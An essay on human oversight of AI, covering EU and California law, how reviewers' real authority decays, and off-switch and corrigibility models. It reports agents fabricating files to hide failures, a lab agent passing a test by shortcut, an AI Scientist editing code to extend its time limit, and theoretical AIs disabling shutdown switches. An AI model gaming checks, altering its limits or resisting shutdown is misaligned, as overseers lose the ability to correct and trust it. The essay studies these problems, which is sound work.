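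The clerk's yes or no is trivial monitoring. The name is a little unfair, because stopping a fraudulent payment is not trivial, and the formal model deliberately ignores how much a stop matters. But it identifies a limit on the clerk's authority, since the clerk can block a payment to the wrong supplier but can't redirect it to the right one. Chiodo and colleagues argue that British and EU law pays too little attention to the differences between such arrangements and can therefore scapegoat people for failures outside their control.

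They favor involved interaction because it gives the person more chances to notice problems and bring in their own values. But the more often a person and a program hand work back and forth, the harder it becomes to predict the outcome or explain it afterward. Chiodo and colleagues see an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. So an employer can't settle who is to blame just by giving the clerk more to do. It could give the clerk the invoices and enough time to read them, or accept responsibility for the payments itself.

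### How the law writes authority into the role

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. When an organization relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

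Baum and Laux's worry about the perfunctory approver concerns a gap in the wording of Article 22. European data-protection authorities tried to close it in guidance they adopted in 2018. The guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data. By that standard, Article 22 still applies when a person routinely signs whatever the software produces.

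The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the companies that build high-risk systems and the organizations that use them. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the builder must supply a system that people can effectively oversee. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong), disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop the system safely. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the organization may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

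The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organization must also suspend a system's use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, so the organization has a power to stop the system that sits above the individual reviewer.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, whose software assigns jobs, sets pay and closes workers' accounts. The directive requires overseers to have the competence, training and authority they need, "including for overriding automated decisions", as quoted by the law firm Ogletree. Platforms should also provide enough staff for this work, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The directive reserves the most serious decisions for humans. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the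 EU's database of legislation, a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

The directive also requires platforms to name a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss decisions with workers. A platform must give written reasons for closing an account no later than the day the closure takes effect. If a worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If a decision has infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent a repeat, which can mean changing the software, including its objective, or abandoning it.

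California's privacy agency finalized rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. They cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Businesses that use it must notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A business is exempt from these duties if a person who knows how to interpret the software's output analyzes it along with other relevant information and has the authority to make or change the decision. Because the exemption depends on this authority, businesses have a reason to describe their reviewers as having it.

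| | Competence | Power to change the result | Protection of the overseer from reprisal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 22 and guidance** | Reviewer must be competent to change the decision | Yes, under the guidance | None in the article | Applies |
| **AI Act, Articles 14 and 26** | Competence, training and support | Yes, including a power to stop the system | None in either article | Postponed |
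| **Platform Work Directive** | Competence and training | Yes, and a human must decide on closing accounts | Yes | National laws due, mostly missing |
| **California's rules** | Reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output | Yes, if the business wants the exemption | None in the test for human involvement | Compliance due by January 1, 2027 |

The largest difference is in the column on reprisal. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. Separate articles protect the platform's workers when they complain or exercise their rights. If a worker shows facts that suggest a retaliatory dismissal, the platform generally has to prove it had another reason. The AI Act requires "support" for overseers, which could include backing them when they overrule a system, but the Act doesn't clearly say so.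 General employment or whistleblower law may help in some cases. California's vetoed bill on clinicians concerned the same gap.

### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that this law took effect on July 27. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

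The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management. So for now, a company that ranks job applicants with AI has no duty under Article 26 to give its reviewers authority. The GDPR may still require human intervention if the company rejects applicants automatically.

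The Platform Work Directive required member states to pass national laws by December 2, 2026. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by the day before the deadline. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) put the final count at four out of 27. Most of the EU therefore still lacks national legislation to implement the one law in the comparison that expressly protects overseers from reprisal.

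### A right that nobody can use

Even when these laws apply in full, a legal right to overrule may change little. Managers can include the right in a job description and then give the reviewer too many cases, too little training or a strong incentive not to object. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* observes that companies asked to document their oversight tend to point to an organizational chart and assume this is enough.

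The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a detailed version of this objection in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It lists twelve mistaken assumptions. Two are about technology: that systems will operate only under the conditions their designers expected, and that they will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern the combination of people and machines:

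- Automation does not influence human judgment.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises the system.
- Operators have the authority to decide.
- People and machines work better together.
- Operators have suitable means of overriding the system.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a system's defects.

The other three conditions are about the operators. They must know what to do, be able to do it and have fitting intentions. The Supervisor takes the last of these from Sterz and colleagues.

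Poland's public job centers illustrate several of these. From 2014 to 2019 they used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the right to change a person's category. But they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that right, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. An adviser in such an office had formal authority (the right to decide under a written rule) but lacked real authority (effective control over the decision).

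Between 2016 and 2019, under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the figures differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the Supervisor, many processed them without proper review because performance targets favored volume over accuracy. Giving employees more power to overrule the system would not have helped much while those targets stayed in place.

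The Supervisor argues that oversight is still worthwhile, but that organizations must create the conditions for it, starting with stable jobs, fair pay and enough time. Social media moderators, for instance, often have only seconds to judge disturbing material that software has flagged. The Supervisor also recommends training, clear interfaces, audits and feedback from the people affected. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it says organizations should presume that the system is in effect making the decisions and apply safeguards accordingly. It also rejects using oversight as an excuse to deploy a defective system.

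Crootof and colleagues reach a similar answer from the history of regulation. American rules for railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices already draw on research into how people work with machines, and cover design and training as well as the operator's duties. Failures in these industries kill people, so regulators can justify heavy costs. It is unclear whether a government would pay for comparable care in a job center.

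The reply is convincing about what good oversight requires, but much of that would have to come from the organizations whose decisions the overseer is supposed to check. More time and better training would have helped the Polish advisers recognize a wrong category, but would not have helped an adviser whose manager had forbidden changes. That adviser needed protection from the manager, which a right to overrule the software does not provide.

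## The case that authority decays with use, and the case that it moves to a higher level

Some of the advisers in Poland's job centers had little real authority from the start, but other reviewers begin with enough time, proper training and supportive managers. Researchers disagree about what happens to this second group once the system has been in use for months or years. Some predict *drift*, in which people who held real authority gradually come to supply only inputs or signatures. Others expect people to stop approving individual actions but stay in control by setting limits in advance and stepping in when something important goes wrong.

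### Approving what you cannot check

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how someone can lose control of decisions without losing the right to make them. It attributes the gap between formal and real authority to unequal information, as did the sociologist Max Weber, who noticed how much power officials have over the bureaucracies that employ them.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate must pick one project from several that look alike at first. At least one would turn out very badly, so picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each person may or may not learn what the projects are worth. If the superior learns, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she doesn't, she approves the recommendation, because any other project would be a guess. She has the right to refuse it, but she expects to do worse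 by refusing.

Let *E* be the probability that the superior finds out, and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. The subordinate's recommendation decides the outcome when only the subordinate finds out, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

The subordinate could be an AI system and the superior a human reviewer. For example, the system might have a usable proposal in 90% of cases, while the reviewer has time to reach an independent view in 60%. If the workload then grows, the reviewer might have time to do so in only 10%.

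| | Reviewer has an independent view in 60% of cases | Reviewer has an independent view in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer settles the case** | 60% | 10% |
| **The system settles the case** | 36% | 81% |
| **Neither has a usable answer** | 4% | 9% |

The company has not changed any rules, and the reviewer can still reject any proposal. But the system used to settle about a third of the cases and now settles four-fifths.

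The overrule rate also falls. Suppose that when the reviewer and the system both know the options, they favor the same one 80% of the time. In 100 cases the system makes 90 proposals, and a reviewer who looked into all of them would reject 18. The reviewer with time for 60% of cases rejects about 11 of those 18 and approves the other 7. The hurried reviewer rejects about 2 and approves 16. The overrule rate drops from 11% to 2%, although the quality of the proposals hasn't changed.

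Reviewers may check less even without time pressure, because checking adds less as the system improves. Suppose the reviewer's favorite option is worth 1 and the alternative 0. If the system makes a proposal in half of all cases, and its proposals match the reviewer's favorite 80% of the time, trusting it yields 0.4 on average, so checking can add up to 0.6. If it makes a proposal in 90% of cases instead, trusting it yields 0.72, and checking can add only up to 0.28.

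The model assumes that the subordinate's favorite project never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing, and this assumption matters a great deal for AI. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects could do harm, even an uninformed superior can use her authority by withholding approval until the subordinate proves that the project isn't harmful. The clerk who confirms payments to suppliers could likewise insist on seeing each invoice. But the clerk needs evidence that they can verify, and an AI system's own account of its reasons may not qualify.

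### When a better AI makes people try less

Aghion and Tirole see some benefit in the superior's loss of control, because a subordinate whom nobody second-guesses has more reason to look for good projects. Software doesn't need that incentive, so when an AI system takes over part of the work, the organization has to worry instead about how hard the humans try.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt the model to this situation. An organization gives the final decision either to an employee or to an AI. The AI finds the organization's best option with a fixed probability, while the employee has to work to learn what the options are worth. The more often the AI's choice prevails, the less the employee gains from that work and the more tempted they are to "fall asleep at the wheel".

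Suppose the employee gets half as much personal benefit from the AI's choice as from their own. In a simple version of the model, if the AI finds the best option 40% of the time, an employee with the final say learns enough to choose in 80% of cases, and an employee without it in 60%. If the AI finds the best option 80% of the time, these figures fall to 60% and 20%. The employee tries less in both arrangements, but much less when the AI has the final say. Moving someone from overseer to sensor could therefore make them less effective as a sensor.

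A better AI can leave the organization worse off. Suppose the best option is worth 1 to the organization and the employee's choice is worth 0.8 on average. Without an AI, the employee in this simple version learns everything, and the organization gets 0.8. If the organization lets an AI decide, and the AI finds the best option 30% of the time, the employee makes less effort and the organization gets about 0.69. The AI has to find the best option 75% of the time before the organization gets 0.8 again.

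Athey and colleagues conclude that an organization may do better with an AI that is less reliable than the best one it could have. It may even want an AI whose choices its employees dislike, because they will work harder to avoid those choices. This holds only if people's effort responds strongly to the quality of the AI and their aims are close enough to the organization's. If the AI is nearly perfect, the organization should let it decide. The model can't show how real employees respond. It covers only their motive to pay attention, and even well-motivated reviewers can lose control in other ways.

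### How a reviewer loses control

The most direct reason authority decays with use is the number of cases. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports that Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases. AI agents add to the problem because they can produce so much material for each case. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, which produced a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read it, so checking 16 such answers would take a full working day.

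Automation bias affects even people who have the time. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model always follows her own view once she has one, but real reviewers may defer to the machine. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems or followed faulty prompts. The error rate was around 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the information to catch the mistake. People are also more likely to agree with a proposal if they see it before forming their own opinion. Reviewers have little reason to stay alert when a system is nearly always right, which is why Passi and Singh think reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

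Over time, reviewers may lose the skill to recognize errors. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants. An experienced operator could bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshot in both directions. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who had spent years monitoring an automatic system might handle the plant like a beginner. Operators would have to take over when something had gone wrong, which is when the job demanded more skill than usual.

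The veteran would also lack a feel for the current state of the plant. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but someone who has to take over in an emergency can't do that. People also can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

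Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time depended on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, which the next generation would not have. The best automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might therefore require the most spending on training. The World Economic Forum article raises the same worry about a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them.

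Workplace targets can prevent even a reviewer who spots every error from correcting them all. Suppose a reviewer must finish 120 files in eight hours. Approving a file takes 3 minutes, including the check, and overruling the system takes 20, because the reviewer has to write a justification. That leaves time for at most 7 overrules a day. If 18 of the 120 proposals are wrong, the reviewer must let 11 of them through or miss the target. Managers who look only at the numbers would conclude that the employee is productive and the system is right 94% of the time. In the Robodebt scheme, targets of this kind led employees to process debt notices without proper review.

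The interface can narrow the reviewer's role further. Passi and Singh observe that a confirmation prompt often takes less work to build than a clear record of the agent's actions. A prompt that asks for a yes or no leaves out the options the system rejected and the assumptions it made. People then rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed automated tests.

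These causes can reinforce one another. A reviewer with too many files approves more of them without studying them, gets less practice at judging them, and so takes longer to check the next difficult one.

### A loop through training

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also suggest that careless approvals could change the AI. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings and evaluate agents partly by how often users reject the results. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads well, even though an alert one might have studied it and withheld approval. If developers count every approval as a success, training will favor whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and oversimplified, easily skimmed plans. Later overseers, even alert ones, will then have less information for judging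 the AI's work.

A related danger is that a model could learn which failures people tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop as a possibility and support its parts separately. They cite research in which agents hid failures from their users, for example by fabricating files, and evidence that users prefer and trust models that flatter them. The loop would also be hard to notice from approval figures, since these would improve as oversight got worse.

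Their remedies target different links in this chain:

- Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's.
- The agent may take routine actions alone, so that people save their attention for decisions that need judgment.
- Employers plant known errors in the agent's output and check whether reviewers catch them. A miss can trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.
- Reviewers take turns, rest, and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
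- Employers remove targets that discourage scrutiny, and do not assign reviews to people who benefit from approval.

Many of these measures, such as planted errors and compulsory breaks, should keep working as reviewers tire, because they don't depend on the reviewers' judgment. But measuring how people review is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employers could use the data to rate staff. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors carry some of that risk, though an employer could reduce it by telling reviewers afterward which errors were tests.

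Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the view that the problem might solve itself as users learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person must follow as they happen. Better explanations of those actions would help, but explanations can be wrong, and no interface makes a six-hour session less tiring.

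### When the rule itself does harm

According to Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) in *Humanwashing*, Green mainly objects to the laws and policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. These policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green finds no empirical evidence that the policies improve decisions. Requiring oversight can even make matters worse, because it reassures the public. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, and avoid responsibility when the algorithm harms someone.

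Wilson and colleagues call this kind of reassurance "humanwashing", after greenwashing. They trace some of its appeal to an ambiguity in the word "loop". Keeping a friend in the loop only means passing on news, whereas an engineer's control loop takes in measurements and sends out commands. A "human in the loop" may therefore sound like someone who gives commands, even if the person only receives information. Wilson and colleagues also write that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, gave companies a reason to say that a human played a role in their systems, because it excluded such systems.

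The objection is still relevant in the United States. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in current proposals for AI in government, from the White House's National Policy Framework to state bills.

The harm such a rule does depends on what the agency would have done without it. If the agency adopts a flawed algorithm only because a token reviewer satisfies the law, the rule has made people worse off. If it would have run the algorithm with no reviewer, as Michigan did with MIDAS, even poor review may catch some errors. The World Economic Forum article proposes that the law require reviewers to show they can override the system. Such a test would make it harder to pass off a token reviewer as a safeguard, if it covers recognizing errors as well as operating the override.

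### Supervising from higher up

People who expect authority to move to a higher level agree that someone who approves hundreds of actions will stop reading them, and conclude that approving every action is a poor way to oversee an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". The company found that experienced users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. It interprets this as a change from approving actions to monitoring them. It opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action, because they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

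Anthropic sells the agent it studied, so it has a commercial interest in fewer compulsory approvals. But the idea is older than coding agents. Aghion and Tirole describe *contingent delegation*, in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop the work later at some cost. Suppose a store manager lets an AI agent order stock, and canceling an order costs $200. The manager leaves a $50 mistake alone but cancels an order that would lose $5,000. If large mistakes are rare, the manager seldom overrules the agent but still controls the orders that matter. Aghion and Tirole also describe superiors who build a reputation for overruling subordinates only in important matters, to avoid discouraging initiative. They distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping because the superior may let a subordinate's choice stand in a small matter despite knowing of a better option.

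The software engineer Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, calls the most advanced stage of such work "management by exception". Software dispatches tasks to many agents, and the person mostly steps in when something goes wrong. The person can also use authority before the work begins by limiting which files the agents may open, how much money they may spend and which actions need approval. A limit set once applies to every action that follows, so it doesn't depend on anyone staying attentive.

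All this requires the supervisor to notice the exceptions, because a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh say that a person overseeing an agent needs knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behavior, and the chance to intervene in time.

One example comes from a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A supervisor who checked only the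 results would have seen no reason to intervene.

Another task in the same laboratory shows how an expert can monitor an agent without reading everything. The agent had to determine when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first looked at a plot of the two front legs. These legs should move in opposite phase, so if the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. The check takes seconds, but Ryo had to know how flies walk and which error the plot would reveal. The check would also miss some mistakes, since the plot could still look plausible if the agent assigned each label to the neighboring video frame.

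Limits set in advance can fail too. The company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist to automate research and limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A spending cap or time limit gives a person authority only if the agent cannot change it.

Anthropic concedes that programming is unusually easy to supervise from a distance, because people can test and compare code before they release it. Where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it, the change may be slower or take another form. Bainbridge's more basic concern is that if a computer makes a decision because it can consider more factors than a person can, the person can judge only whether the result seems acceptable, and may have no good basis for doing so. Supervising at a higher level reduces the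 number of decisions people must check, but it still relies on skills that they may lose if they never do the work.

### What each side predicts

Both sides expect people to reject fewer individual proposals the longer a system is in use. They disagree about when people will still step in and which errors they will miss.

| | If authority decays | If authority moves to a higher level |
|---|---|---|
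| **Overrules** | Fall even when proposals are no better or cases get harder | Fall mainly in minor cases and continue where much is at stake |
| **Interventions, such as stopping an agent or changing its limits** | Become rarer, or come only after the damage | Continue, and may rise before leveling off |
| **Missed errors** | Rise, including serious ones that a fresh reviewer would catch | May rise for minor errors, while serious ones stay rare |

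A low overrule rate therefore isn't enough to decide between them. In 100 cases, the hurried reviewer in the earlier example overruled the system about 2% of the time and approved 16 bad proposals. Suppose instead that the reviewer still has time to form an independent view in 60% of cases, but the system has improved so much that only 3 of its 90 proposals are bad. The reviewer would then catch about 2 bad proposals and approve 1 instead of 16, with the same overrule rate of about 2%.

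Aghion and Tirole point out another difficulty with counting overrules, which is that subordinates don't propose what they expect their superior to reject. A superior who never overrules anyone may therefore still strongly influence what subordinates propose. A model trained on approvals could behave similarly. It might have learned to avoid proposals that reviewers would rightly reject, or merely to present bad proposals so that reviewers accept them.

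Interruptions are also ambiguous. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt its agent more because they give it harder tasks. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend longer on a review as the agent's work becomes more complex, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. If they do neither, they may have stopped reviewing. An organization can find out how many errors get through by planting some, or by having a second person redo a random sample of approved cases without seeing the system's answer.

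## Whether an AI that treats commands as evidence will keep obeying them

A time limit or stop button gives people no control over an AI that can change or disable it. Engineers can try to put such controls out of the AI's reach, but some researchers also want the AI to have its own reason to leave them alone. In the best-known proposal, the AI doesn't know exactly what people want and treats their commands as evidence about it. A person who presses the stop button probably knows something the AI doesn't, so the AI does better by complying. Because the AI complies for the information the command provides, researchers disagree about whether it would still comply once it could get that information elsewhere.

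### The off-switch game

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which a person and a robot both score points for achieving what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Older papers call this framework cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

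Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *u*, which the robot doesn't know. It has three options:

- Act at once, which yields *u*.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields *u*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

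A rational person who knows *u* allows the action if *u* is positive and stops it if *u* is negative. Waiting therefore yields max(*u*, 0), the larger of *u* and 0, and its average value over the robot's probabilities is E[max(*u*, 0)]. For every possible *u*, max(*u*, 0) is at least as large as both *u* and 0, so its average can't be lower than E[*u*], the value of acting, or 0, the value of switching off. If the robot assigns some probability to positive values of *u* and some to negative values, waiting is strictly better than both.

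The robot must also assume that the person's decision depends on *u*. If it treats a button press as a random event, it learns nothing about *u* by waiting and has no reason to wait.

### A person who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people, such as an unaccompanied toddler in a driverless car, shouldn't have access to an off switch. The car is nearly certain about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving. In general, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against the person's errors.

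Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A person who never errs would allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for their decision is worth 9. Now let the person make the wrong choice at rate *e*. They block a good action with probability 0.9*e*, which forgoes a gain of 10, and allow a bad one with probability 0.1*e*, which incurs a loss of 20. Waiting is then worth 9 − 11*e*, which is more than 7 only if *e* is below about 18%.

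| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| **99%** | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| **99.9%** | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01*e* | 0.2% |

A person who errs 5% of the time can stop a robot that is 90% sure its action is right, but not one that is 99% sure. The person checks as well as ever but loses the veto because the robot has become more confident. This differs from the case of tired or hurried reviewers, who lose real authority because they check less. It happens whether or not the robot's confidence is justified. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result, that with a fallible person the AI will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

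The example treats all mistakes as equally likely, but people may err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that allows for this. If the robot's belief about *u* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*. Here *S* measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and *C* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is attractive when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions closely follow the action's value.

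The result also assumes that consulting the person doesn't reduce the payoff. If it reduces the payoff by 1 in the example, the 18% limit falls to 9%. Freedman and Gleave show in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) that small changes to this assumption, or to the assumptions that the game is played once and that the person is rational, can produce an AI that doesn't defer.

Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this gives the robot more incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

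### What happens when the AI has learned enough

The most influential objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI that defers to people because they know more about its proper goal would do even better to learn the goal by observing them and then pursue it without them. An AI that foresees this may resist shutdown now so that it can finish learning and act later.

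In the example, waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time is worth 8.45. Suppose the AI could instead disable its switch, study the person's past choices and then decide for itself. Studying many choices can average out the person's occasional mistakes, so the AI might misjudge actions only 1% of the time. Deciding for itself would then be worth 8.89, so the AI would disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about *u*.

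One possible reply is to keep the AI's uncertainty broad, so that it never finishes learning. Yudkowsky answers that deference requires people's behavior to reflect the right goal, and if it does, the AI can learn the goal from that behavior. If no observation could show which goal is right, the AI would eventually stop looking, average over the remaining possible goals and treat that average as a fixed goal. It would then have no more reason to defer than an AI that had been certain from the start.

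If an AI stops obeying commands, people lose little if it has learned the right goal, but a great deal if its way of learning leads it to a wrong one, because more evidence then only makes it more certain of that goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. Because the AI is uncertain about the color, it would presumably listen to people's views on that, but not to their objections to the paperclips.

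### When the AI has the wrong model of the person

Always obeying a person can produce worse results than sometimes disobeying, even when nothing has gone wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from a series of orders and may then disobey. If the robot's model of the person is accurate, always obeying is the best policy only when the person never errs. In simulations with fallible people, the robot disobeyed more as it learned, and it gained more value than a robot that always obeyed.

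When a robot's model left out something the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient and still did better in the end than the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also tested a robot that obeyed the first ten orders while checking whether its model could account for them, and kept obeying if the model couldn't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

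*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make an AI ignore a stop command. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, the AI's code has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The AI is still uncertain about the person's preferences, as its designers intended, but neither value gives it a reason to stop, so it takes the risky action and ignores the command to shut down. In half of these cases, or 5% of all cases, the person loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the person can earn from the rest.

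Carey then adds a fixed rule that the AI must shut down when told. The person can now order the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else, which earns 0.9 on average. The loss returns if the faulty AI can take a route on which nobody can press the shutdown button. Milli and colleagues' test period would not catch every such fault either, because an AI that confuses shutting down with some other action might calculate that it was predicting the person's orders perfectly.

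Even an AI with an accurate list of possible goals may not learn the right one in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. After each has placed one block, putting the next on the side is the only good move toward the shape the person wants. For the other shape, the side and the top are equally good. A robot that assumes the person moves as if working alone therefore counts a side block as only two-to-one evidence for the right shape. If it began with a probability of 30% for that shape, the side block raises it to only 46%, so the robot finishes the wrong one. The person cannot prevent this whenever the robot begins more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape.

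Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is for the robot to interpret moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so the robot can infer from a side block which shape the person wants. The person can then correct the robot whatever it believed at first. This is good evidence that better interpretation can strengthen people's control, but the proof covers only tasks in which the players can match each goal to a distinct move. The right goal must also be among those the robot considers, and in Carey's example it was not.

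### When the person sees only part of the situation

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI has obtained code for deleting some files and can see which version of the operating system the code suits. The person can see which version the computer runs. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

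| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average value of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the AI instead runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So even an AI that shares the aims of a perfectly rational person bypasses that person half the time.

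Garber and colleagues also prove that if either player knows everything the other knows, that player can decide alone without any loss. The AI can therefore always defer if it can tell the person everything it has observed, and never needs to defer if the person can tell it everything they have observed. In this model, a person who reports everything can become purely a sensor, and making it easier for people to report to the AI may remove its reason to accept a veto.

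Giving the person more information can make the AI ask for approval less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waited for approval when the person knew only the first digit of the version number. When the person knew the full number, the AI's best plan was to run one type of code without asking. The person could then infer from a request for approval that the code was of the other type, which helped them decide. The average value rose from 1 to 1.33, although the person had a say in fewer cases.

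Each time the AI bypasses a person, that person benefits according to the game's score. But Garber and colleagues warn that the score may leave out something the person cares about. If it does, the AI could be bypassing the only player who might notice the omission.

### Obedience that doesn't depend on information

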